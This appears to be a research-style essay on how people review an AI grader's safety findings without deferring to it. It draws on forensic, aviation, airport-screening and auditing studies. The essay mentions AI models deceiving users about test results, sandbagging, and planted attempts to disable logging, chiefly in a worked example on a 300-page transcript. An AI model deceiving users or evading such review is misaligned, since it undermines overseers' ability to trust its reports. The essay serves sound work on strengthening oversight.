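What a reviewer sees first partly determines how many of the grader's errors they miss. A team can withhold the grader's verdict until the reviewer has formed a judgment. It can also remove the grader's explanation, or require the reviewer to argue against a finding before accepting it. Most of the evidence on these procedures comes from forensic science and short experiments with online workers, and it is stronger for some procedures than for others.

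### Blind review of a sample

In a blind review, the reviewer never sees the AI grader's verdicts. Someone else draws a sample of transcripts, removes the grader's scores and comments, and shuffles the files. The reviewer grades each transcript, and the team then compares the two sets of verdicts and re-examines the disagreements.

The sample should mix transcripts that the grader flagged with ones it passed. Suppose the reviewer of the invented batch gets the 60 flagged transcripts and a random 100 of the other 940, without the grader's verdicts. About 41 of these 160 contain a violation. If a missed violation and a false alarm are equally bad, the reviewer should report a violation when the evidence is at least about three times as common in violations as in harmless transcripts. When the reviewer knew the grader had passed a transcript, the evidence had to be 93 times as common. So a reviewer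 who can't tell which transcripts the grader passed has much less reason to approve them by default.

There is good evidence from forensic science that outside information changes experts' judgments. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, showing confirmation bias. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *A Biased Opinion* reports that invented DNA results influenced people more when the fingerprints were harder to match. Blind review is therefore probably most useful for questions such as whether a model was manipulative,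 and least useful for questions such as whether it opened a particular file.

Removing the scores isn't enough if reviewers can infer them from the order of the queue. Fingerprint databases rank the possible matches for a crime-scene print. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) tested whether this ranking affects the people who check the matches. The researchers inserted 160 crime-scene prints into the ordinary casework of 23 qualified examiners, who didn't know about the study. Each print came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. The researchers either left out the true match or placed it at various positions from top to bottom. The examiners made 55,200 comparisons.

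The examiners failed to identify 27% of the true matches, and a match's position in the list had no overall effect on that rate. But they spent longer on a match when it came first, and when they worked quickly they were more likely to miss one lower down. They also made 49 false identifications, mostly near the top of the lists. Dror and Wertheim thought 37 of these might be clerical slips, but the other 12 were also mostly near the top.

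The false identifications are weaker evidence of bias than they appear. The researchers seem to have moved only the true match, so the other candidates near the top were probably also the most similar to the crime-scene print. In a later experiment in the same report, which also altered the scores, the position of the match had no significant effect, even on how long examiners took. The safest conclusion is that hurried examiners may neglect items low on a ranked list. Dror and Wertheim did not go as far as recommending shuffled lists, because a good ranking might help examiners work faster or more accurately. This benefit matters less in a blind review, where the reviewer has to read the whole sample anyway.

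Some forensic examiners object that context makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* counters with a model by Bill Thompson, in which irrelevant information that lowers an examiner's threshold for a match can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. Both points apply to transcripts. A reviewer would judge badly without the system prompt, the user's request and the tool results, but doesn't need to know the grader's verdict or that the company hopes to release the AI model next week.

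Blind review is slow because nothing directs the reviewer to the important lines. It also can't prevent errors the reviewer would have made without seeing the AI's verdict. It isn't always necessary, since pairs of inspectors in Cymek's study did roughly as well whether or not the second inspector saw the first one's marks.

### Judging first, then seeing the verdict

A team that wants reviewers to use the grader's work eventually can delay showing them the verdict. Forensic scientists have a well-developed version of this called sequential unmasking, which *Sequential Unmasking* introduced for DNA evidence in 2008. The examiner analyses the crime-scene sample and writes down the result before seeing the suspect's sample. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on this order partly because of the inquiry into the Mayfield error.

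The original procedure lets examiners change their analysis afterwards as often as they like, provided they document the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) point out in *Context Management Toolbox* that documenting a biased change doesn't make it less biased. Their stricter version, linear sequential unmasking, requires examiners to record their confidence in the first analysis and limits later changes. A tentative judgment is easy to justify revising, but revising a confident one might require a second examiner to review the evidence blind, or a laboratory could forbid it.

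Dror and colleagues propose this procedure without testing it. The closest experimental evidence is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which studied cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. Online workers looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first and could then revise. Still others had to wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. The analysis covers 199 people.

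| | No AI | AI suggestion shown at once | AI suggestion with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Also chose the best substitute when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Would like to use the system frequently (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

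Forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing the AI's wrong suggestions. It didn't improve their overall accuracy, so they probably did worse when the AI was right, by roughly five percentage points. If the same changes applied to the hypothetical batch, reviewers would fix about six more of the grader's 30 errors but overturn nearly 50 more of its 970 correct verdicts. The five-point estimate is too uncertain to take literally, but it is another reason to re-examine a disagreement before changing the verdict.

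People found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though the differences in trust and liking could be due to chance. Across all the designs with AI, people tended to do best on the questions the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. A safety team that lets its reviewers choose the tool they like most may therefore end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest AI errors.

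Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people above the median and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could be chance. The paper concludes that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think hard. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient (21 and 17 points), so the gap between them is less clear than the paper suggests.

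Forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In the meal experiment, answering first was not significantly better than waiting 30 seconds.

Answering first has another advantage, which the experiment didn't measure because it scored only final answers. People who answer first are in the same position as people with no AI, who picked the right ingredient 49% of the time when the AI would have been wrong. Unlike a 30-second wait, answering first produces a judgment that the grader's verdict didn't influence, and if a safety team saves that judgment, it still has it even if the reviewer later changes their answer.

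The procedure fails if reviewers treat the first answer as a formality. A reviewer who knows the verdict is one click away may enter "no violation" without reading much. Asking for page numbers with the first answer would make this harder, but would add a few minutes per transcript.

### Evidence without labels or explanations

A team can also show reviewers passages and logs without the AI's labels, scores or reasoning. In the fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, search results and quotes alone did not cause the harm that the AI's verdicts caused.

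A confidence score alone can change how people judge evidence. Stewart and Kukucka randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84 to three candidate faces and asked 149 online participants to compare them with a suspect's face. On a seven-point similarity scale, participants gave the candidate with the highest score an average of 4.21 and the one with the lowest 3.20. But they were equally likely to identify each candidate as the perpetrator. Only 21 participants made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item attention check, so many may have barely noticed the scores. A careful reader might be more influenced by the scores or better able to set them aside.

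The order of the evidence matters too. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, extend the forensic procedure to decisions in general, arguing that people can reach different conclusions from the same information in a different order. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* summarises the rule as starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a worksheet for laboratories that want to apply it. A reviewer of a transcript would read the log of tool calls early because it records what the model did. They would read the model's own account later, since reading it first may lead them to interpret the log to fit.

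Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the effort of just trusting it. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made them accept fewer wrong suggestions on harder mazes, especially when the explanations were simple, but made no difference on easy mazes. Higher pay for accuracy also helped, unlike the bonuses in the fact-checking and number-checking experiments.

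An explanation is useful if checking it takes much less work than doing the task. A reviewer can check "The model reported 200 tests on page 288, but the log on page 212 shows 140" in two minutes. Three paragraphs on why the model seemed evasive may take as long to check as the transcript takes to read. A finding of "no violation" can't come with a useful explanation of this kind, because no single page can show that the rest of the transcript contains no violation.

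*AI Watchdog* cites another study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial AI solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw a complete solution. Withholding the AI's work can therefore make reviewers more likely to accept its mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to show the evidence first, show the explanation after the reviewer has answered, and require the explanation to consist mostly of page references.

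### The case against the finding

Before approving a finding, a reviewer can write down the strongest case against it. The best recent evidence for this comes from *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 people did writing tasks with an AI system that gave them a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, a second had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

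Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. Participants still thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a procedure by its popularity. Doing both exercises may have been no help, or even harmful. Reviewing a plan for a piece of writing differs greatly from reviewing a transcript, but a safety finding also depends on assumptions that someone can list and check.

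Ghosh and colleagues say the meal experiment made people consider why the AI might be wrong. None of the three forcing designs in its results did that, so the experiment offers little support for this procedure. In the experiments by Recchia's and Jain's teams, AI-written arguments for both sides made people defer less but didn't clearly make them more accurate.

Writing objections can easily become routine. After 40 findings, a reviewer may write "the context could be misleading" every time. An AI model could write the objections instead, but it may miss the same problems as the grader. It is better to require the reviewer to name something that would overturn the finding if it were in the transcript, and then look for it. For a "no violation" verdict, the reviewer would name the part of the transcript most likely to contain a violation and read it.

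### One finding from start to finish

Suppose an auditing agent reports that a model deceived a user about software testing. The agent quotes four passages from the 300-page transcript. On page 288, the model tells the user that the software passed its tests. The log shows that the model ran 140 of the 200 tests.

A coordinator who won't judge the case divides the transcript into 100 blocks of three pages and replaces the agent's claim with the neutral question of whether the model's statements about testing matched what it had done.

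| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system prompt, the user's first request and the log of tool calls | Which tests the model ran, with page numbers |
| 2 | 16 unmarked blocks in their original order: the four with the agent's quotes and 12 drawn at random | Whether each statement about testing matches the log, then a provisional answer with confidence from 1 to 5 |
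| 3 | The whole transcript, with a search tool | The assumption behind the provisional answer, the searches made to test it, and an unaided answer that can't be edited later |
| 4 | The agent's verdict and reasoning | Any change of answer, the passage that prompted it, and the new confidence |

After stage 2, the reviewer thinks the model's statement was false, with a confidence of 4. This judgment assumes the user wanted all 200 tests. The reviewer searches for the user's mentions of tests and finds page 251, where the user tells the model to ignore the 60 slow ones. The reviewer now answers that the model didn't deceive the user, again with a confidence of 4.

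The reviewer then sees the agent's reasoning. The agent emphasises a line from page 279, where the model wrote in its private reasoning that the user "probably won't check the slow ones". The reviewer had read this line in stage 2 and did not think it important. The agent calls it evidence of concealment, and the reviewer changes the answer to "deceived".

The reviewer may be right to change, but there is no new evidence, only a new interpretation of a line the reviewer had already seen. The case should go to a second blind reader if any of these things happen:

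- The reviewer reverses an unaided answer that had a confidence of 4 or 5.
- The reviewer changes an answer without citing a passage they hadn't read before.
- The unaided answer has a confidence of 1 or 2.
- The reviewer and the agent still disagree after stage 4.
- The coordinator's random draw picks the case, as it does for one in ten of the rest.

The first rule comes from Dror and colleagues, and the others adapt their idea to AI findings. The random draw keeps the second reader from assuming that every case they receive is in dispute. That reader goes through the first three stages with a new random set of blocks, without seeing the first reviewer's notes. If the second reader also finds page 251 and clears the model, the team has two unaided judgments that contradict the agent's, and should not sign off on the claim of deception until it resolves the disagreement.

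At two minutes a page, the 48 pages in stage 2 take a little over an hour and a half, compared with ten hours for the whole transcript. The log and the search take extra time. A team could make time for this on the few findings that a release decision depends on, but probably not on every flag.

### The agent's choice of passages

Hiding the verdict doesn't remove the agent's influence, because the agent also chose four of the passages. If those four are about testing and the random blocks are mostly about installing software, the reviewer will easily guess which ones the agent picked and what it thought of them.

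Forensic examiners have a similar problem when they receive one suspect's print and nothing to compare it with. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes evidence line-ups, in which the examiner has to pick the right sample from among others that don't match. For a transcript, the coordinator could draw the other passages from places where the model reports on its own work. The agent's choices would then stand out less, and the reviewer could see whether the model's other reports were honest.

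Random sampling can correct a distorted picture of what is typical. Suppose the model described its testing honestly in 15 of the 96 blocks that the agent didn't quote. A random sample of 12 of those 96 would include at least one honest description about 89% of the time. But it would have a one in eight chance of including page 251, and if two particular blocks were both needed to clear the model, it would include both less than 2% of the time. To have a 90% chance of including one particular block, the coordinator would have to sample 87 of the 96.

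This is why stage 3 includes a search. In the example, the reviewer finds page 251 by thinking of a reason the claim might be wrong and looking for evidence of it. A reviewer who didn't think of that reason would probably miss the page. The team could have a second AI agent look for passages that favour the model, but one agent can repeat another's mistake. The METR investigators found that their second analysis agent made a misleading account worse.

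Sampling pages from a transcript also can't show what the agent did outside it. If the agent tried 20 conversations and the model lied in one, the lie is real, but a reviewer who sees only that transcript may think such lies are typical. The coordinator should therefore give the reviewer a list of every attempt, including abandoned branches, and pick some at random for the reviewer to read.

When an agent reports that it found no deception, there are no quotes to disguise, and a random sample of its sessions can show whether it misjudged the conversations it had but not what it never tried. To check for such gaps, a reviewer can, before opening the agent's report, write down the situations in which they would expect this model to lie, and then see how many of them the agent tested.

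## Testing reviewers, keeping their skills and setting their duties

A reviewer can follow every step of a blind review and still miss most of the errors in the findings. The team can't tell this from the sign-offs, because it doesn't know which approved findings were wrong. Airports have a similar problem with staff who search X-ray images of luggage, and many airports deal with it by adding fake weapons to the images.

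### Fake weapons in real luggage

Threat image projection software inserts a prerecorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software reveals at once whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. This gives each screener a hit rate, the share of fakes they reported. The fakes also make targets less rare, which should weaken the prevalence effect.

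Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million fake threat images and 728 screeners. They compared hit rates on the fakes with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly one and a half times the odds of finding the real item.

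The fakes measure a useful ability, but they overstate how well screeners perform. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, while their average hit rate on fakes had climbed to around 90% by the end of the study. Some fakes are easy to recognise because they look artificial. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Screeners may also have memorised the fakes, since each of the airport's two collections held about 1,000 images and staff had to replace only a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise in hit rates came from memorisation and how much from better screening.

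The feedback can also mislead. If a screener reports a suspicious object and a message appears that it isn't a fake, the object may be a real weapon. Screeners who have only encountered fakes may take the message to mean that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to continue covert tests alongside the planted fakes. Their study had no comparison group working without fakes, so it is evidence that planted targets can measure vigilance but not that they improve it.

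### Seeding errors in a queue of findings

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone places in the review queue to test whether reviewers catch it. The most realistic ones are the grader's own past mistakes. If a blind review shows that the grader passed a transcript containing a violation, the coordinator can later give that transcript, with the grader's original verdict and explanation, to a reviewer who has never seen it.

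A team with too few real grader mistakes to test reviewers with can take a transcript with a confirmed violation and write a false "no violation" verdict in the grader's style. Changing the transcript itself is riskier. If someone inserts an attempt to disable logging on page 140, the log on page 141 may still show everything working normally, and reviewers will learn to look for such mismatches. To test how reviewers check an auditing agent's report, the coordinator could remove an abandoned conversation from the list of attempts, or change a label to imitate Gray Swan's mislabelled runs.

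The queue also needs some findings known to be correct, because a reviewer who challenges everything will catch every seeded error. Some airports can similarly show complete prepared images of bags, with and without weapons, which lets them measure false alarms too.

Seeds must not end up in the results. Suppose the coordinator adds 30 transcripts with missed violations to the invented batch of 1,000, about the same rate as at the airport. If reviewers correct 24 of them and nobody removes the seeds, a true violation rate of 5% is reported as 7.2% (74 of 1,030). The coordinator should keep the list of seeds outside the review tool and remove the seeds after the reviewer signs off but before anyone else sees the findings. The coordinator also has to be easy to reach, in case a reviewer finds a planted attempt at sabotage and raises the alarm.

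Adding seeds to measure reviewers' performance also changes their task. If missing a violation and reporting a false one are equally bad, the 30 seeds lower the likelihood ratio needed to overturn an unflagged transcript's verdict from 93 to about 23. Reviewers should therefore become more willing to report a violation, so the miss rate measured during seeding may not hold after it stops.

Reviewers may come to recognise planted test items by an old date, an earlier model's writing style, or a colleague's warning. The coordinator can ask them after each session which items they think were planted. If they guess much better than chance, the team needs new test items.

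### What a perfect score proves

If a reviewer misses a share *m* of errors like the seeded ones, the chance that they catch all *n* seeds is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If they do catch them all, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate is the value of *m* that makes this chance 5%. That value is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Seeded errors, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
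|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A reviewer who catches all 30 seeded errors may still miss as many as one error in ten. A single miss among the 30 raises that upper limit to about 15%. If a reviewer checks 40 findings a day and 3% of them are seeded errors, it takes about five weeks to test the reviewer on 30 seeded errors and about a year to test on 300.

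A team can establish a low miss rate sooner by pooling results. If ten reviewers each catch 30 out of 30 planted errors, the upper bound on their average miss rate is 1%, although each person's own results still allow a rate as high as 10%. The bound applies only to errors like the ones planted in the test. A reviewer who catches 30 false claims that tests were finished might not notice sandbagging.

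A strict pass mark would be unfair to good reviewers. Someone who misses only 5% of errors has about a 21% chance of catching all 30 seeded errors, so requiring a perfect score would fail them about four times out of five. Buser and colleagues found that airports needed about 100 fake threats per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is luck. They cite a recommended minimum of 0.8 for scores that have consequences for the individual, and reaching that level took 214 fake threats on average. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends combining a lot of data and using a large, representative set of threats. A safety team with 30 seeded errors per reviewer can use the results to judge its process, but it shouldn't discipline anyone because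 of them.

A team can also use seeded false flags to estimate how many of the grader's flags reviewers should have overturned in the example of a published review statement, where they overturned 16. If reviewers catch 80% of the seeds, the best estimate is 20 (16 ÷ 0.8). If the seeds are easier to catch than the real errors and reviewers catch 95% of them, the estimate falls to 17, and the team will think its review was better than it was.

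### Learning from failures

Seeds can also train reviewers, if they find out which ones they missed. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people operated a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Those who encountered some of the aid's rare failures in training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly, though the training might not remove complacency completely.

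Experiencing an aid's failures may only help people guard against the kind of failure they experienced. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had some of their 24 participants experience faults that the automated alarm missed, and only told the others that failures could happen. Those who experienced the misses relied less on the alarm afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and made as many commission errors. A reviewer who has practised only on missed violations may therefore still accept false flags, so training should include both.

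Explaining the problem had the opposite effect to experience in Skitka's experiment, reducing only commission errors. It would make sense to combine the two, although the experiments were small or short and nobody has tried the combination on safety reviewers. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Their conclusion is compatible with the reductions in these experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate".

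Telling reviewers how often the grader fails probably isn't enough. In the first experiment in Skitka's report, students thought the aid failed to announce almost one event in five, about three times the true rate. They still followed most of its wrong instructions.

### Practice, rotation and workload

Reviewers who regularly work without AI keep practising the skills they need to check it. The evidence that this preserves those skills is indirect. The colonoscopy studies suggest that people may perform worse without AI during periods when they also use it, but the studies didn't test a remedy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes similar concerns about pilots after the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the crew stalled the plane after the autopilot shut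 off. Automation had made flying much safer, but it had also left pilots with fewer chances to handle a plane in difficult conditions.

Practice doesn't solve complacency, according to Parasuraman and Manzey, who found it in experts as well as novices. A reviewer may search well in a Friday session without AI and still skim the grader's verdicts on Monday. The sessions needn't be extra work, though, because reviewers already work without AI in a blind review. A team can rotate its reviewers through the blind sample to get both practice and an independent check.

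Shorter sessions may also help. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, cites a study in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Twenty minutes is too short for a long transcript, which can take hours to read. A team could look for its own limit by comparing how many seeds reviewers miss early and late in a session.

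Reviewers could also rotate into other work over a period of months. A reviewer who spends some weeks writing scenarios or running evaluations would learn how tests go wrong, which is hard to learn from reviewing a queue of verdicts. This is a reasonable inference from the research on skill formation, but no experiment has tested it on reviewers.

Workload limits are easier to justify, because an overloaded reviewer can't check findings properly, however skilled or motivated. The limit should depend on the amount of reading, not the number of findings. At two minutes a page, someone who can read attentively for six hours a day gets through 180 pages, so one 300-page transcript takes most of two days. When the queue exceeds the limit, the team should record the remaining findings as unreviewed instead of asking people to read faster.

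### Checking what reviewers approved

A team that re-examines only the findings its reviewers rejected gives them a reason to approve, because their approvals are never checked. The team also can't find the errors that reviewers mistakenly approved. If a reviewer of the invented batch catches 30% of the grader's 30 errors and overturns nothing else, the team will re-examine 9 justified rejections and none of the 991 approvals, which contain the other 21 errors.

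A random sample of 50 approvals would contain only about one of these errors and would have a one in three chance of containing none. Seeds reveal a careless reviewer much faster. But any errors in the sample are real, so over several months the sample can show whether the seeds are too easy. The people who re-examine the sample should work blind.

### Making reviewers accountable

In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, making students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

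Later evidence is also mixed. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on AI-assisted hiring in which reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision didn't help, but giving them several separate ratings of a candidate instead of one overall score did. In a thesis on accountability, Wilkins points out that much of the older research concerned interactions between people and may not apply to automation.

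Feeling responsible may not be enough either. Students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them felt as responsible as those who worked alone, but missed more defects. In Skitka's first experiment, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though off-loading responsibility could be a cause or a consequence of relying on the aid.

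What reviewers are held accountable for probably matters more than whether they feel responsible. If a manager counts only how many findings reviewers clear each day, accountability will encourage them to approve quickly. Seeds, which are test findings with known answers, let the manager judge accuracy instead. Without them, the manager usually has no correct answers to check reviewers' decisions against.

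### Two air-defence systems

An organisation's rules can also affect how much its staff rely on a machine. Kahn and colleagues compare the US Army's Patriot system with the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically under human supervision.

Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, and critics thought the training relied too much on rote drills and too little on judgment. Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, it misidentified coalition aircraft and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was not in fully automatic mode, and a person confirmed the wrong target.

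The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each contact and taught them in training that the equipment could fail. But in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a descending military aircraft.

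The comparison can't show which policy is safer, because Kahn and colleagues don't give accident rates and the two services had different missions. But it is a good reason to train reviewers to recognise when the grader is right, especially under pressure, and not simply to distrust it.

### What laws and professional standards require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, and can disregard or override that output. With some exceptions, it also requires at least two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. The general duty is mainly about awareness, and Skitka's results suggest that awareness is at best a partial remedy.

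The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law regulates. An AI grader that scores another model's safety tests doesn't obviously belong to either group, so Article 14 probably won't cover it.

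Financial auditors are a closer comparison, because they also check claims made by a company that wants a good result. Their international standard on managing audit quality is ISA 220 (Revised). The Professional Regulation Commission's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 220 (Revised)*, which adopts its text, lists automation bias among the biases that can weaken an auditor's scepticism. It also lists other obstacles to scepticism, including tight deadlines and overreliance on automated tools. It suggests warning the team when bias is more likely, involving more experienced people, and reviewing some work in more depth, but only as examples of what a team may do.

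The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the standard, gives more practical but also non-binding advice in its *Technology Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). One example is a tool for setting materiality, the size of error that would matter to readers of the accounts. Such a tool may require an explanation only when the auditor changes the preset figure. The guidance suggests asking why the preset figure is appropriate. A review tool could likewise require a written reason for approving the AI's verdict, so that overruling it no longer takes more work than approving it.

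Another suggestion is that when software identifies a risk, it should prompt the auditor to say whether they agree. This may achieve little by itself, since adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect in Skitka's experiment.

The same guidance describes an auditor checking a garden centre's books with software that offers 50 standard searches for unusual entries. A more experienced colleague points out that weekend entries are normal for this business, but sales in December and January, when it is closed, are not. The auditor adds a search for those sales. A safety reviewer who knows the model well could similarly add a dimension to a grader's standard list.

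Auditing rules still lag behind AI. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) notes that some firms now use AI systems whose reasoning is hard to understand, and that suppliers often limit what they disclose about their tools. People in the profession called human oversight non-negotiable, even for more autonomous systems, in feedback published by the IAASB (2026). The board doesn't plan to publish its guide to using and overseeing technology during an audit until April or May 2027.

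Nuclear operators have a more specific procedure called independent verification. The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) describes it as a second qualified person checking the condition of equipment at a different time, without relying on the first person's report. The equivalent for a reviewer of AI safety findings is to open the transcript and the run's configuration instead of reading the grader's summary. The procedure works best for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a valve is open, and is harder to apply to a judgment about a model's motives.

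| Rule | What it requires | Does it include a measured hit rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the AI Act | System design that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias | No |
| ISA 220 (Revised) | Emphasis on scepticism, with optional measures against bias | Not in its guidance on bias |
| Nuclear independent verification | A separate check of the equipment itself | No |
| EU rules on threat image projection | More training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold | Yes |

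Rules written for advanced AI don't appear to settle how far an evaluator may rely on AI. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for rigorous evaluations and qualified evaluation teams, but doesn't seem to limit the use of AI graders or require tests of the people who review them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved, which is different from disclosing how much of the evaluators' work was done by AI.

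### When a duty to review protects a bad system

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Green thinks the policies can then do harm, because an agency can justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to its human reviewer, and blame the reviewer when the algorithm fails. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* similarly criticizes the assumption that transparency, explanations and human review largely solve the problem of accountability.

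The objection applies to safety findings. If reviewers accept 70% of the grader's wrong verdicts, their approval raises the odds that a verdict is right only from about 32:1 to 46:1. Readers told that "humans reviewed the results" will probably assume the review did much more, and may trust the finding more than they would have trusted the grader alone.

Companies can give reviewers a meaningful duty by making it depend on measured performance, as the EU does for airport screeners. For example, a company could call a finding "human-reviewed" only if its reviewers' recent results on seeded errors put the upper bound on their miss rate at 10% or less, and otherwise describe it as AI-graded. Meeting that limit would take 30 seeded errors with no misses, or 46 with one. Green similarly recommends that agencies produce evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on that oversight.

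Giving reviewers a duty and measuring how well they perform it can still legitimise a flawed system if the test is too easy. A company that writes its own planted errors has an incentive to make them easy to catch. An outside evaluator could write them instead, and publish the reviewers' hit rate beside the results of a blind re-reading of findings they had approved. If reviewers caught 95% of the planted errors but the re-reading kept turning up other errors they had missed, readers would know not to rely on the 95% figure.
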